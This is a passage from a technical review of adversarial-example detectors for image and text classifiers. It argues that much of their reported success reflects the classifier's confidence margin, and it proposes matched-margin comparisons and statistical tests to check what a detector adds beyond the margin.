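Lu, Chen and Yu trained the detector on pooled examples from all five values of κ, which gave it five times as many attacked images. Every detection rate was below 45% on both datasets. This suggests that unfamiliar attacks were not the whole problem, since a more varied training set should have helped if they were.

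They describe this as ruining the detector, but on CIFAR-10 nearly all the damage was at low confidence. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the rate at κ = 0 dropped from 89.2% to 44.6% and the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.84. At κ = 20 and above, the rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that near-ties and confident examples leave different patterns of LID values, and no single rule available to the detector fits both. The detector would then catch fewer near-ties without catching more confident examples.

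Examples made on a different network gave mixed evidence. On MNIST with κ = 40, Carlini-Wagner examples made on another network fooled the target network about 95% of the time. LID detected 36.3% of all the attacked images, compared with 48.9% when the attack used the target network itself. The detector had trained on the same attack with the same κ in both cases, so the drop looks like sensitivity to unfamiliar attacks. But κ controls the margin only on the network used to make the example, and the margin on the target network may be quite different. The low detection rates on CIFAR-10 (1.0% at κ = 0) reveal little about the detector, because the target network still labelled 96.3% of those images correctly, which means most of these attacks had failed.

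### A mixture that imitates clean confidence

Yang and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison. Their own detector starts from a leave-one-out score, which is how much the probability of the predicted class falls when a pixel is blanked. This score varies more from pixel to pixel in attacked images near the boundary, and the detector uses its interquartile range to measure how suspicious an image is.

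That version failed on confident examples, as KD, LID and Mahalanobis did, presumably because probabilities near 1 barely change. ML-LOO therefore also measures the same spread for neurons in the middle layers, before the softmax compresses the values, and combines the results with logistic regression.

For the mixed-confidence test, Yang and colleagues attacked a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, drawing κ at random for each image from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. They chose this range so that the attacked images would have a distribution of confidence comparable with that of the originals. They measured confidence as −log(1 − p₁), which is better than the probability itself because it doesn't saturate. With two classes, it equals log(1 + eᵐ), which is almost exactly the logit margin m once m exceeds about 3. They trained the detectors on 1,000 attacked images and their originals, and tested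 them on other images. In the table, KD+BU combines kernel density with Feinman and colleagues' dropout score.

| Trained on | Tested on | KD+BU: AUROC | LID: AUROC | Mahalanobis: AUROC | ML-LOO: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | κ = 0 | 0.623 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| κ from 1 to 29 | κ = 0 | 0.623 | 0.445 | 0.641 | 0.711 |
| κ from 1 to 29 | κ from 1 to 29 | 0.620 | 0.649 | 0.640 | 0.840 |
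| κ from 1 to 29 | κ = 50 | 0.829 | 0.816 | 0.966 | 0.988 |

LID and Mahalanobis scored almost perfectly on near-ties but only a little better than guessing on the mixture, even though both had again been trained on the attacks they were tested on. This is strong evidence that much of their earlier success depended on confidence, or on something closely correlated with it. At a false positive rate of 10%, LID caught 19% of the mixed attacks, Mahalanobis 21% and ML-LOO 59%. ML-LOO's higher rate suggests that the middle layers hold some information about the attack that the margin doesn't.

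This result is only suggestive, because Yang and colleagues compared histograms of the two groups and didn't pair images of equal margin. ML-LOO could still be exploiting any remaining difference in margin. KD+BU's AUROC at κ = 0 was only 0.623, although its dropout component had caught 95% of such examples in Carlini and Wagner's tests. The two papers used different networks, and their results don't explain this discrepancy.

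The training set still matters a great deal. On the same kind of attack with κ = 0, LID's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.445 when its training set changed from near-ties to the mixture. An AUROC below 0.5 means that LID now ranked near-ties as slightly less suspicious than clean images. This fits the explanation for why pooled training failed. The unfamiliar-attack account is therefore partly right, but whether an attack is unfamiliar seems to depend on where it stops.

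Yang and colleagues' transfer test supports this. They trained the detectors on Carlini-Wagner examples and tested them on other attacks, including JSMA and the Boundary Attack. JSMA alters a few selected pixels until the classifier's label changes. The Boundary Attack searches for a nearby image that the classifier mislabels, using only the classifier's decisions.

| Tested on | LID: AUROC | Mahalanobis: AUROC | ML-LOO: AUROC |
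|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| JSMA | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.991 | 0.964 | 0.994 |
| PGD | 0.763 | 0.818 | 0.879 |
| FGSM | 0.610 | 0.730 | 0.796 |

The detectors carried over almost perfectly to the three attacks that stop near the boundary, but did worse on the two that don't aim for it, PGD and FGSM. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because the detectors also worked on JSMA, whose changes look nothing like those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Small margins don't quite explain the FGSM result, though. Schweighofer and colleagues found that FGSM left their network *less* sure than it was about clean images, so a detector of small margins should have caught many of its examples. PGD and FGSM also spread fine noise over the whole image, and the detectors may have done worse because their training lacked that kind of noise.

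### When confident examples are easier to detect

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, had reported the opposite trend. Their detector records the activity of neurons in a late layer as a code with two or four levels per neuron, then compares it with stored codes from natural and attacked images. They write that adversarial examples with high confidence in the wrong label tend to have more abnormal codes and are easier to detect, while attacks such as DeepFool, which change the image just enough to flip the label, are sometimes hard to detect. They present this as an experimental finding but don't report results across a range of confidence levels. Consistent with this trend, DeepFool became much easier to detect when it had to push the original class out of the top five.

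This doesn't really contradict the LID results. Raising the confidence moves the margin towards that of clean images, which hides the attack from a detector that relies on small margins, but it usually also takes a larger change to the image, which leaves more traces for other kinds of detector. If the attack goes on long enough, the margin becomes abnormally large. When Yang and colleagues trained on the mixture, all four detectors did best at κ = 50, which could reflect either the larger change or the excess margin. If the SafetyNet claim is right, that detector works best when the margin is large, so feature detectors don't all depend on small margins.

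SafetyNet also needed a separate check for near-ties, which rejects an image when the second-highest probability is more than a quarter of the highest. Since p₂/p₁ = e^(−m), where m is the logit margin, the check rejects images with m below log 4, or about 1.39. The check alone rejected 7.22% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images. SafetyNet's results with this check on therefore come partly from a deliberately added margin detector.

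### Margin controls in two recent detectors

Newer detectors have outperformed the ones tested in the experiments up to 2019. In *A Few Large Shifts*, LID reached an AUROC of only 0.68 on PGD for CIFAR-10, even with PGD in its training set, compared with 0.97 in Yang and colleagues' tests on another network. Whether newer detectors have the same problem depends on how they work, and finding out requires controlling for the margin. For two of them, such controls were incomplete.

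RLT, the detector in *A Few Large Shifts*, combines two scores and needs no attacked images for training. One score comes from small networks that try to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and it is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The other, called LT, applies learned transformations to the image. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it averages

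log(H · Δℓ) − log(Δz)

over the transformations. H is the entropy of the classifier's output on the original image, and the paper includes it deliberately to emphasise inputs near the decision boundary. Δz is the change in the network's features. Δℓ is the squared distance between the output on the transformed image and a vector with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others.

Δℓ makes the score depend on the margin a second time, because it doesn't compare the new output with the old one. If a transformation leaves a two-class model's output unchanged, Δℓ = 2(1 − p₁)², which is 0.46 for a top probability of 0.52 and about 0.0000002 for a logit margin of 8. H falls from 0.69 to 0.003 between the same two inputs. A near-tie can therefore score far higher than a confident input even when both are perfectly stable, unless Δz offsets the difference.

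LT nevertheless had an AUROC of 0.986 on PGD and 0.971 on the Carlini-Wagner attack for CIFAR-10. PGD tends to leave large margins, which would lower LT, so real instability under the transformations probably contributes. This PGD run, with a budget of about 5/255, may also have left smaller margins than usual. The combined RLT score squares both parts after normalising them on clean images, so it can also flag an input whose LT is unusually *low*, as it might be after an attack that makes the classifier far too confident. The paper's main experiments don't vary the attack's confidence or include the MSP, so we can't tell from them how much of the performance a margin rule would match.

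*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) does report the MSP. Its detector is a second network, the verifier, and the score is one minus the verifier's probability for the class that the original classifier predicted. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, so before further training this score equals one minus the MSP. The verifier then trains on attacks designed to fool both networks. On CIFAR-10, the trained verifier had an AUROC of 0.791 and the MSP had 0.027.

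Vashagh and Razavi-Far optimised each attack against the detector under test, so the two detectors faced different images and that difference doesn't measure what the verifier adds to the margin. The MSP's AUROC of 0.027 means that in nearly every comparison of an attacked image with a clean one, the classifier was more confident on the attacked image. On those images, a rule that flagged unusually high confidence would have scored 0.973. The verifier's advantage comes from its training on attacks. In an ablation without that training, its AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.010, about as low as the MSP's, as one would expect from a network that had stayed close to a copy of the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't vary the attack's confidence separately. To find out whether the trained verifier still depends on the classifier's margin, they would have to score the same attacked images with both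 detectors.

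## How to compare attacked and clean inputs at equal margins

To test whether a detector responds to anything besides the margin, a researcher has to compare attacked and clean inputs with equal margins. Most benchmarks contain few such inputs, so the researcher has to create or select them. Five designs help, but each introduces a new difference between the attacked and clean groups.

| Design | What it holds fixed | New difference |
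|---|---|---|
| Continue each attack to a margin drawn from clean inputs | Distribution of margins | Larger perturbations at larger margins; some attacks fail |
| Select clean inputs with small margins | The near-tie | Clean near-ties are unusual inputs |
| Make near-ties without an attack | The near-tie | Traces of blending or noise |
| Apply changes of equal size that keep the label | Size of the change | The label stays right and the margin usually stays large |
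| Match, stratify or reweight existing inputs | Margin, within a tolerance | Fewer usable inputs, and only at margins that both groups share |

### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 100 attacked and 100 clean inputs, and 90 of the attacked inputs and 10 of the clean ones have small margins. A detector scores every small-margin input 1 and every other input 0. The AUROC is the fraction of the 10,000 pairs of one attacked and one clean input in which the attacked input scores higher, with each tie counted as half.

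| Attacked input's margin | Clean input's margin | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Small | Small | 900 | 450 |
| Large | Large | 900 | 450 |
| Large | Small | 100 | 0 |

The total is 9,000 points, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Among the small-margin inputs alone, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.50. The same is true of the large-margin inputs.

A hypothetical second detector ignores the margin and flags 80% of attacked inputs and 10% of clean inputs in both margin groups. Its AUROC is 0.85 in each group and overall. It scores lower than the first detector on the pooled test, even though it is the only one that detects anything about the attack other than the margin.

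### Checking the match

Before scoring the detector on a matched set, the researcher should score a margin-only baseline on it. If the margins match, the baseline's AUROC falls to about 0.5. If it stays well above 0.5, a detector can still score above chance on the set by responding to small margins.

Comparing averages is not enough. *An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio*, a guide for health researchers, checks its matches by the standardised difference in means, as is common. But two groups can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. If ninety clean texts have a top probability of 0.999 and ten have 0.55, while every attacked text has 0.954, both groups average 0.954, yet the MSP has an AUROC of 0.90.

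The far-boundary text data fail this check, because Yin and colleagues equalised only the average probability. Against TextFooler on two-class SST-2, the MSP's AUROC fell only from 0.880 to 0.819, so it kept 84% of its advantage over random guessing. We therefore can't tell from these texts whether information beyond the margin contributes to ADDMU's AUROC of 0.880 on the same attack.

A baseline that uses only the margin can have an AUROC of 0.5 even when attacked and clean inputs have different margins. If half the attacked inputs have smaller margins than every clean input and the other half have larger ones, a rule that flags small margins has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but a rule that flags margins outside the clean range separates the groups perfectly. A histogram of the two groups would show this difference. A stricter check divides the margins into narrow bins, uses half the data to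 find the share of attacked inputs in each bin, and uses those shares as scores for the other half. If the margins are matched, the AUROC of these scores should also be close to 0.5.

### Continuing each attack to a chosen margin

This design changes the attack's stopping rule:

1. Record the margins of a set of clean inputs that nobody will attack.
2. For each input to attack, draw a target at random from those margins.
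3. Continue the attack until the wrong class leads by the target. If it overshoots, move part of the way back.
4. Record every attack that cannot reach its target.

Matching attacked inputs to clean inputs by margin gives both groups the same distribution of margins, including near-ties. A far-boundary attack sets only a minimum probability, so no attacked inputs fall below it. Yang and colleagues came closer to matching the clean distribution with their mixed-confidence attack.

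Larger targets generally need larger perturbations. Let the true class lead by m₀ logits in the original, and let the wrong class lead by m₁ after the attack. The difference between those two logits has to change by at least m₀ + m₁. If it can change by at most L per unit of distance, then

‖x* − x‖ ≥ (m₀ + m₁) / L

In the linear PGD example, the attack has to change each pixel by 8 steps to flip the label and by 16 to restore the original margin. Text attacks can also need larger changes to reach a larger margin. For the news item about a five-year investment, Yin and colleagues' ordinary attack changed one word and stopped at a probability of 63%, while the far-boundary attack changed three words and reached 95%.

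A detector that relies on traces in the pixels may do better at large margins only because the perturbations there are larger. This may have happened when Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet. To separate perturbation size from margin, a researcher can have every image attack use its full perturbation budget and control only the final margin. With text, the researcher can at least compare examples with the same number of changed words.

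Failed attacks can also bias the comparison. On SNLI, the Pruthi attack succeeded on 74.4% of texts under the ordinary rule but on only 50.9% when the wrong class had to reach a probability of 0.7. About a third of the texts it could fool therefore dropped out, and the remaining ones may be unusually easy to attack. Lowering the required probability for the texts that dropped out would make the attacked margins too small again. It is better to leave those texts out, remove clean inputs with the corresponding margins, and report how many attacks failed. Researchers should also check that the longer attacks didn't change the true label.

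### Clean inputs that are already close to a tie

The opposite approach keeps the attacked inputs as they are and selects clean inputs with equally small margins. It requires a large supply of clean inputs but no new attacks.

Clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong should form a separate group. A successful attack always produces a wrong label, whereas most clean predictions are right, so a detector that recognises errors of any kind could separate attacked from clean inputs even at equal margins. Comparing attacked inputs with these natural mistakes removes that difference. The comparison works well for near-ties but needs many more clean inputs for confident attacks. If the classifier's probabilities match its accuracy, about 48 of every 100 two-class predictions made with a probability of 0.52 are wrong, but only 5 of every 100 made with 0.95. Finding 100 natural mistakes at 0.95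 would therefore take about 2,000 clean inputs at that probability.

Even near-ties can be scarce. Yin and colleagues list about 800 validation texts for SST-2, and their BERT classifier labels 92.4% of that dataset correctly. That leaves about sixty mistakes, and not all of them will be close to a tie. When a detector is only guessing, the standard error of its AUROC on n₁ attacked and n₂ clean inputs is about

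√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)]

With the 90 attacked and ten clean near-ties from the worked example, the AUROC of a detector that guesses has a standard error of 0.097, so a measured AUROC of 0.65 would be compatible with guessing. Adding 80 clean near-ties would reduce the standard error to 0.043.

Clean near-ties also tend to be odd inputs, such as blurred photographs, sarcastic reviews or sentences that people would disagree about, while the attacked inputs mostly started out as ordinary ones. A detector can then separate the groups by a difference that the attack didn't cause. One can check for this by running the detector on the original versions of the attacked inputs and comparing their scores with those of the clean near-ties. If the detector already ranks the originals as more suspicious, at least part of its success comes from the kind of input and not from the attack.

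Some apparent classifier mistakes are labeling errors in the dataset. If an annotator marked a negative review as positive and the classifier labels it negative, the benchmark counts a correct prediction as a mistake. Labeling errors probably matter most among confident predictions, where real mistakes are rare. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel attacked texts, and the clean controls should be relabeled too.

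### Making near-ties without an attack

If natural near-ties are too few, a researcher can manufacture them. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a simple method to trace a two-class classifier's decision boundary. It takes a training point a from one class and b from the other, forms the blend

x = λa + (1 − λ)b

and raises λ from 0 to 1 in small steps until the classifier's output is about 0.5. The paper calls the result an adversarial example, but nobody has attacked anything, and a person might not give a half-and-half blend either label.

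The step size limits how close to a tie the blend gets. Suppose one class leads by 6 logits at one end of the line, the other leads by 6 at the other end, and the lead changes evenly in between. Each step of 0.01 in λ then changes the lead by 0.12 logits. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the tie is more precise, since ten halvings narrow it to about 0.012 logits. The same search can find any other margin in this range, so blends can match the attacked inputs' margins.

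However, a detector may flag a blend of two photographs because it looks like a double exposure. Blends of two images from the *same* class, made with the same values of λ, control for this because they have similar ghosting but usually a large margin. If a detector flags the different-class blends and passes the same-class ones, it is probably responding to the small margin. If it flags both equally, the blends provide little evidence about whether it responds to the margin.

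Some methods for producing borderline inputs use attacks. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduces DeepDIG, which first generates adversarial examples on opposite sides of the boundary, then runs a binary search between two of them to find an input with almost equal class probabilities. That input may still carry traces of an attack, so it can't serve as an unattacked control.

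Random noise is a less reliable source of near-ties. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) added faint noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the 0–1 pixel scale, to the inputs of several networks. It flipped 6.1% of predictions on CIFAR-10 and 1.8% on STL-10, another set of photographs. Images near a tie after such faint noise were probably near one already, so using them differs little from selecting natural near-ties. With the stronger noise in a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38, so many of those images were confident mistakes rather than near-ties.

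### Changes of equal size that keep the label

A detector may respond to any change to an input, adversarial or not. A researcher can test this by measuring the size of each attack's change, making a harmless change of the same size to the same original input, and keeping the result only if the label stays the same. The detector then scores both the attacked version and the harmlessly changed one.

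*Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) includes a similar noise control. Its detector alters an input repeatedly and measures how far the pixels and logits move. On CIFAR-10, images from three attacks moved farther than both clean and noisy images. This is evidence that the detector doesn't simply flag every altered image. It could still be responding to small margins, because noise that doesn't change the predicted label usually leaves a larger margin than a minimal attack does.

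Random noise also has a different texture from an attack. A closer control would reverse the PGD steps so that each one favours the true class. In the linear example, eight ordinary steps change every pixel by 8/255 and leave the wrong class ahead by 0.14 logits. Eight reversed steps change every pixel by the same amount but leave the true class ahead by 6.14 logits. A detector that responds to pixel traces should flag both images, while one that responds to small margins should flag only the first.

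A detector can also be tested on the images from just before and just after the predicted class flips. In the linear example, these are the images after seven and eight forward steps, which have almost the same margin and have been changed by almost the same amount. A detector that flags only the second image is presumably responding to the change of predicted class. Density-based detectors might do this, because after the flip they compare the image with training data from a different class.

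Perturbations of the same size can affect a network's predictions differently. In Kalita and Singh's tests, JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images about half as far as a 10% increase in brightness did (mean ℓ₂ distances of 9.3 and 19.1, measured after the images were enlarged for the network), but it flipped 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightness. The size of the change in the logits is therefore worth reporting alongside the size of the change in the pixels.

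### Matching, stratifying and reweighting

The remaining design uses existing inputs. Epidemiologists have long used it to compare treated and untreated patients, and it has three versions.

Matching pairs each attacked input with the clean input that has the closest margin. Even the closest margin may differ substantially, so the researcher sets a caliper, the largest margin difference allowed within a pair, and drops attacked inputs that have no clean input within it. A narrower caliper makes the margins within each pair more similar but leaves fewer pairs.

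Austin (2010) studied this trade-off in *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching*, using simulations of 10,000 subjects each. Medical studies usually match on the propensity score, the probability that a subject with given characteristics receives the treatment. Austin recommends a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the score's logit (its log odds), which removed at least 98% of the bias when some of the characteristics were continuous. For a single normally distributed characteristic, he cites calculations by Cochran and Rubin in which a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations removed 99% of the bias and a caliper of 1 standard deviation removed 74%.

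When the margin is the only variable to match, matching on it directly is safer than matching on a propensity score. Suppose attacks leave some margins unusually small and others unusually large. Inputs at both extremes then have a high probability of being attacked, so a propensity score could pair a near-tie with an extremely confident prediction.

A caliper of 0.2 standard deviations may also be too wide for inputs with margins near zero. If the standard deviation of the logit margin is 3, the caliper is 0.6, so an attacked input with a margin of 0.1 can match any clean input with a margin between 0 and 0.7. If all the attacked inputs have a margin of 0.1 and their matches' margins are spread evenly over that range, 86% of the clean inputs have the larger margin, and the margin-only baseline has an AUROC of 0.86 on the matched set. The caliper has to be narrowed until that AUROC is close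 to 0.5.

The order of matching also matters, because each clean input can usually be matched only once. *Greedy caliper propensity score matching can yield variable estimates* repeated a match 1,000 times with different random seeds. With a sample of 500, the same data could suggest that a treatment nearly halved the odds of an outcome (odds ratio 0.53) or multiplied them by ten (10.00). Half of the odds ratios were between 1.11 and 1.67, and choosing the nearest partner within the caliper reduced the variation. Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores*, warn that random ordering also lets an analyst pick the most convenient result. Anyone who matches a small set of near-ties should fix the order in advance, or repeat the match many times and report the spread of results.

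Stratifying by margin compares attacked and clean inputs without pairing them. It divides the margins into bins, computes the AUROC within each bin and averages the results. Kalita and Singh did this for the related problem of separating correct from incorrect predictions on clean images. They used ten bins per run, kept those with at least five correct and five incorrect predictions, and weighted them by size. The share of small image changes that left the label unchanged had an AUROC of about 0.70 on the whole data but 0.535 within the bins. The AUROC for a bin with only five predictions of each kind has a standard error of about 0.19, so only the average over many bins and runs is informative.

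Attacked and clean inputs can still have different margins within a wide bin. If a bin covers probability gaps from 0 to 0.2, with the attacked inputs all at 0.05 and the clean ones spread evenly across it, a rule that uses only the margin has an AUROC of 0.75 inside that bin. The baseline check therefore has to be run within the bins too.

Reweighting keeps every input but counts some more than others. In the worked example, giving each small-margin clean input a weight of 9 and each large-margin one a weight of 1/9 makes the clean group look like the attacked group. The cost shows up in the effective sample size:

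(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 811 ≈ 12

The 100 weighted clean inputs carry about as much information as 12 unweighted ones, because ten near-ties account for 90% of the total weight. *Epileptiform activity predicts epileptogenesis in cerebral hemorrhage*, a medical study that grouped patients into broad categories before comparing them, checked this effective sample size after each match. It would also be useful to report in studies of detectors.

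### Matching on the right measure

Inputs matched on one measure of margin can still differ on another. With two classes, probability gaps of 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by only about 0.01, but the corresponding logit margins are 5.3 and 9.9. A caliper of 0.02 on the probability gap would pair these inputs. The margin-only baseline would still detect a consistent difference between the attacked and clean inputs, because AUROC depends only on the order of the values. If the stored probabilities had already been rounded to 1, the baseline would miss the difference.

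With more than two classes, matching inputs on maximum softmax probability (MSP) doesn't ensure that the gap between the top two probabilities also matches. An attack that stops just after the predicted class changes often leaves most of the remaining probability with the original class, whereas a clean input may spread it over several classes. The attacked inputs then have smaller margins than the clean inputs they are matched with, even though the MSP baseline is at chance (0.5). The researcher should also run the baseline with the logit margin and the probability gap.

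An input's distance from the decision boundary is harder to match, because researchers can usually only estimate it. In the robustly trained networks that Ngnawé and colleagues studied, the logit margin tracked this distance closely, so matching inputs on logit margin should roughly match them on distance too. In an ordinary network, the two may not track each other. A detector could then score 0.8 at equal logit margins because it responds to the distance from the boundary, measured in pixels or in the network's internal features. That result would show that the detector uses more than the output scores, but not that it ignores the decision boundary.

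### When the margins barely overlap

Matching doesn't help if the attacked and clean inputs share almost no margins. *Statistical matching for conservation science* gives the example of intact habitat that survives only on mountain tops, all of which are protected. Without unprotected mountain tops for comparison, researchers can't separate the effect of protection from that of location. The paper recommends plotting the two groups' distributions early to see whether matching is worth attempting.

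PGD can produce this kind of mismatch. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with ten-step PGD and measured how well the maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated attacked from clean images.

| Budget | MSP: AUROC |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 |
| 8/255 | 0.023 |

With PGD at 8/255, the attacked image was more confident than the clean one in about 98% of pairs. The few matches available would combine the least successful attacks with the most confident clean images, so the result wouldn't describe PGD in general. It is better to stop each attack when it reaches a target drawn from the clean margins, so that the two sets of margins overlap.

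On a robustly trained network, an attack with a limited budget may not be able to produce inputs with large margins. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that reject an input when its margin is small enough that an attack within the budget could have produced it. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, one of these detectors also rejected 93.6% of clean images. After adversarial training, that fell to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. This suggests that many clean images had larger margins on the adversarially trained network than an attack within the budget could produce. Those images have no attacked counterparts with equal margins, so anyone making the comparison has to exclude them and report the exclusion.

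### From results to conclusions

Every row after the first two applies only if the margin-only baseline is close to 0.5 on the matched set. The conclusions are limited to the classifier, attack and measure of margin tested.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| Margin-only baseline stays well away from 0.5 | The match failed, so the detector's score there settles nothing |
| Few attacked inputs find a clean partner | The result covers only the margins that both groups share |
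| Detector scores high overall and about 0.5 at equal margins, with a narrow margin of error | Its success on the benchmark came from the margin |
| The same, but with only a handful of clean near-ties | Undecided; collect more clean inputs |
| Detector scores about the same overall and at equal margins, well above 0.5 | It uses something besides the margin, though not necessarily a trace of the attack |
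| Detector's score falls at equal margins but stays above 0.5 | It uses other information too; the size of the fall doesn't measure the margin's share |
| Score at equal margins rises as the margin grows | It may be responding to larger perturbations; repeat with the size held constant |
| Detector flags harmless changes of equal size as often as attacks | It detects alteration, not attacks in particular |
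| Detector flags natural mistakes as often as attacks at the same margin | It may detect errors in general |
| Detector flags different-class blends but not same-class blends | It responds to near-ties even when nobody has attacked the input |
| Detector ranks the attacked inputs' originals above clean near-ties | The two groups already differed before the attack |

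## Statistical tests for information beyond the margin

Matched comparisons usually require new attacks or many clean inputs with small margins. A researcher who has only an existing benchmark can still test whether a detector uses anything besides the margin. The tests need each input's margin M, its detector score S, and its group A (attacked or clean).

### The conditional-independence criterion

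A score that is independent of the group given the margin cannot beat the best margin rule by itself, as the equal-margin premise showed. It also cannot help when a detector combines it with the margin. To see why, consider how much more common a margin m and score s are among attacked inputs than among clean ones:

P(m, s | attacked) / P(m, s | clean) = [P(m | attacked) / P(m | clean)] × [P(s | m, attacked) / P(s | m, clean)]

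This is the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging the inputs with the highest ratios catches the most attacks at any given false positive rate. If S is independent of A given M, the last factor equals 1 for every input, so the ratio and the best possible rule depend only on the margin. Kalita and Singh, who apply such tests to prediction stability, prove the same result for detecting a classifier's errors.

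Conversely, if the last factor differs from 1 for some inputs, the best rule using both the margin and the score beats the best rule using the margin alone, at least at some false positive rates.

Kalita and Singh condition on all the logits, which is a stricter test than conditioning on the margin. If a score passes the margin test but fails the stricter one, it contains information beyond the margin, but that information is already in the logits.

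### A detector that adds nothing, and one that does

The earlier worked example, scaled up, has 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean inputs, and 90% of the attacked inputs and 10% of the clean ones have small margins. A redundant detector flags 80% of small-margin inputs and 10% of large-margin inputs, whether attacked or clean. An informative detector flags the same shares of attacked inputs, but only 40% of clean inputs with small margins and 5% of clean inputs with large margins.

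| Margin | Attacked inputs | Clean inputs | Redundant detector flags (attacked / clean) | Informative detector flags (attacked / clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | 100 | 720 / 80 | 720 / 40 |
| Large | 100 | 900 | 10 / 90 | 10 / 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 730 / 170 | 730 / 85 |

The redundant detector's flag adds no information about whether an input is an attack once the margin is known, even though its true positive rate of 73% and false positive rate of 17% look respectable. Among small-margin inputs, 90% are attacks, and the share is the same among those the detector flags (720 of 800) and those it passes (180 of 200). Among large-margin inputs, all three figures are 10%.

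Among small-margin inputs, 95% of those the informative detector flags are attacks, compared with 75% of those it doesn't flag. Its flag therefore changes the odds that an input is an attack even when the margin is known.

The pooled rates alone can't show whether a detector adds information beyond the margin. A detector that flagged 73% of attacked and 17% of clean inputs at *every* margin would add a great deal of information, yet it would have the same pooled rates as the redundant one.

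### A margin-only baseline with two tails

The tests compare the detector with the best rule based on the margin, which is not always to flag small margins. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (Aigrain and Detyniecki, 2019) reports how well the MSP detects several attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. Its AUROC was 0.950 on DeepFool, whose examples had an average top probability of 54%. It was 0.144 on the basic iterative method (BIM), a repeated form of FGSM similar to PGD, because the network was usually more confident on the attacked images than on clean ones.

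Reversing the rule to flag high confidence would raise the BIM figure to 0.856 but lower the DeepFool figure to 0.050. On an equal mix of both attacks, the original rule would average 0.547 and the reversed one 0.453. Judged by either average, confidence would seem almost useless, although it is a strong signal for each attack taken separately.

A two-sided baseline solves this by giving each input a score equal to the estimated share of inputs at its margin that are attacked. The estimate can come from the bins described for checking a match, or from a logistic regression that models the probability of attack as a smooth function of the margin.

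The baseline has to be trained on labelled attacks, so it is fitted to where the benchmark's attacks stop. Many detectors lack this advantage, so scoring below the baseline doesn't mean they are worse in practice. The baseline is meant to measure how much of the benchmark the margin can explain.

### Detectors that read only the outputs

Aigrain and Detyniecki's detector, Introspection-Net, is a small network that receives the logits and predicts whether the classifier's label is right. Its input therefore includes the overall level of the logits as well as the margin, and attacks can change that level. On MNIST, the largest logit averaged 16.5 for genuine images, 10.8 for BIM, 8.8 for FGSM and 3.4 for DeepFool. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that it may be easier for attacks to lower the other classes' logits than to raise the target's.

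| Dataset and attack | MSP: AUROC | Introspection-Net: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BIM | 0.760 | 0.958 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.856 | 0.979 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 0.144 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.950 | 0.890 |

Much of the gap between Introspection-Net and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on CIFAR-10 with BIM comes from using the MSP as a one-sided baseline. Reversing the MSP score reduces the gap from 0.835 to 0.123. Even the smaller gap doesn't measure what information the logits add beyond the margin, because Introspection-Net was trained on examples of each attack and the MSP baseline had no training. Comparing Introspection-Net with a margin-only model fitted to the same examples would measure that.

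The MSP detected DeepFool attacks better than Introspection-Net did, even though the network could in principle have computed the MSP from the logits. The network had to learn one rule for attacks, random noise, images from other datasets and ordinary mistakes, which probably made it less accurate on near-ties. Its AUROC was only 0.698 on CIFAR-10 images that the classifier got wrong because of an added black patch, so it wasn't simply recognising wrong labels.

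LogitGap, a newer score from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), also uses only the logits. It extends the comparison between the top two classes to the top N, and works with raw logits to avoid the distortions of softmax. It was designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, not attacks, but it takes little compute and can serve as an extra baseline for classifiers with many classes.

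Kim and colleagues tried a score that measures how much a deepfake detector's logit changes after a median filter smooths the image. In a pilot with one detector, the logit changed by an average of 31.06 on adversarial images and 0.85 on real ones. In broader tests on six detectors, the score gave good results across all four image sources only with EFFORT, with AUROCs of at least 0.81 on undegraded inputs. The margin-only baseline for such a score should use the logit before filtering.

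### Measuring what the score adds

The most direct test fits two models, one with the margin alone and one with the margin and the detector's score:

1. Divide the data into training and test parts by original input, so that an image and its attacked version never end up on opposite sides.
2. On the training part, fit a two-sided margin-only model, then a second model that adds the score.
3. On the test part, compute the difference between the two models in AUROC and in true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate.
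4. Resample the original test inputs many times with replacement and recompute the differences, which gives an interval for each.

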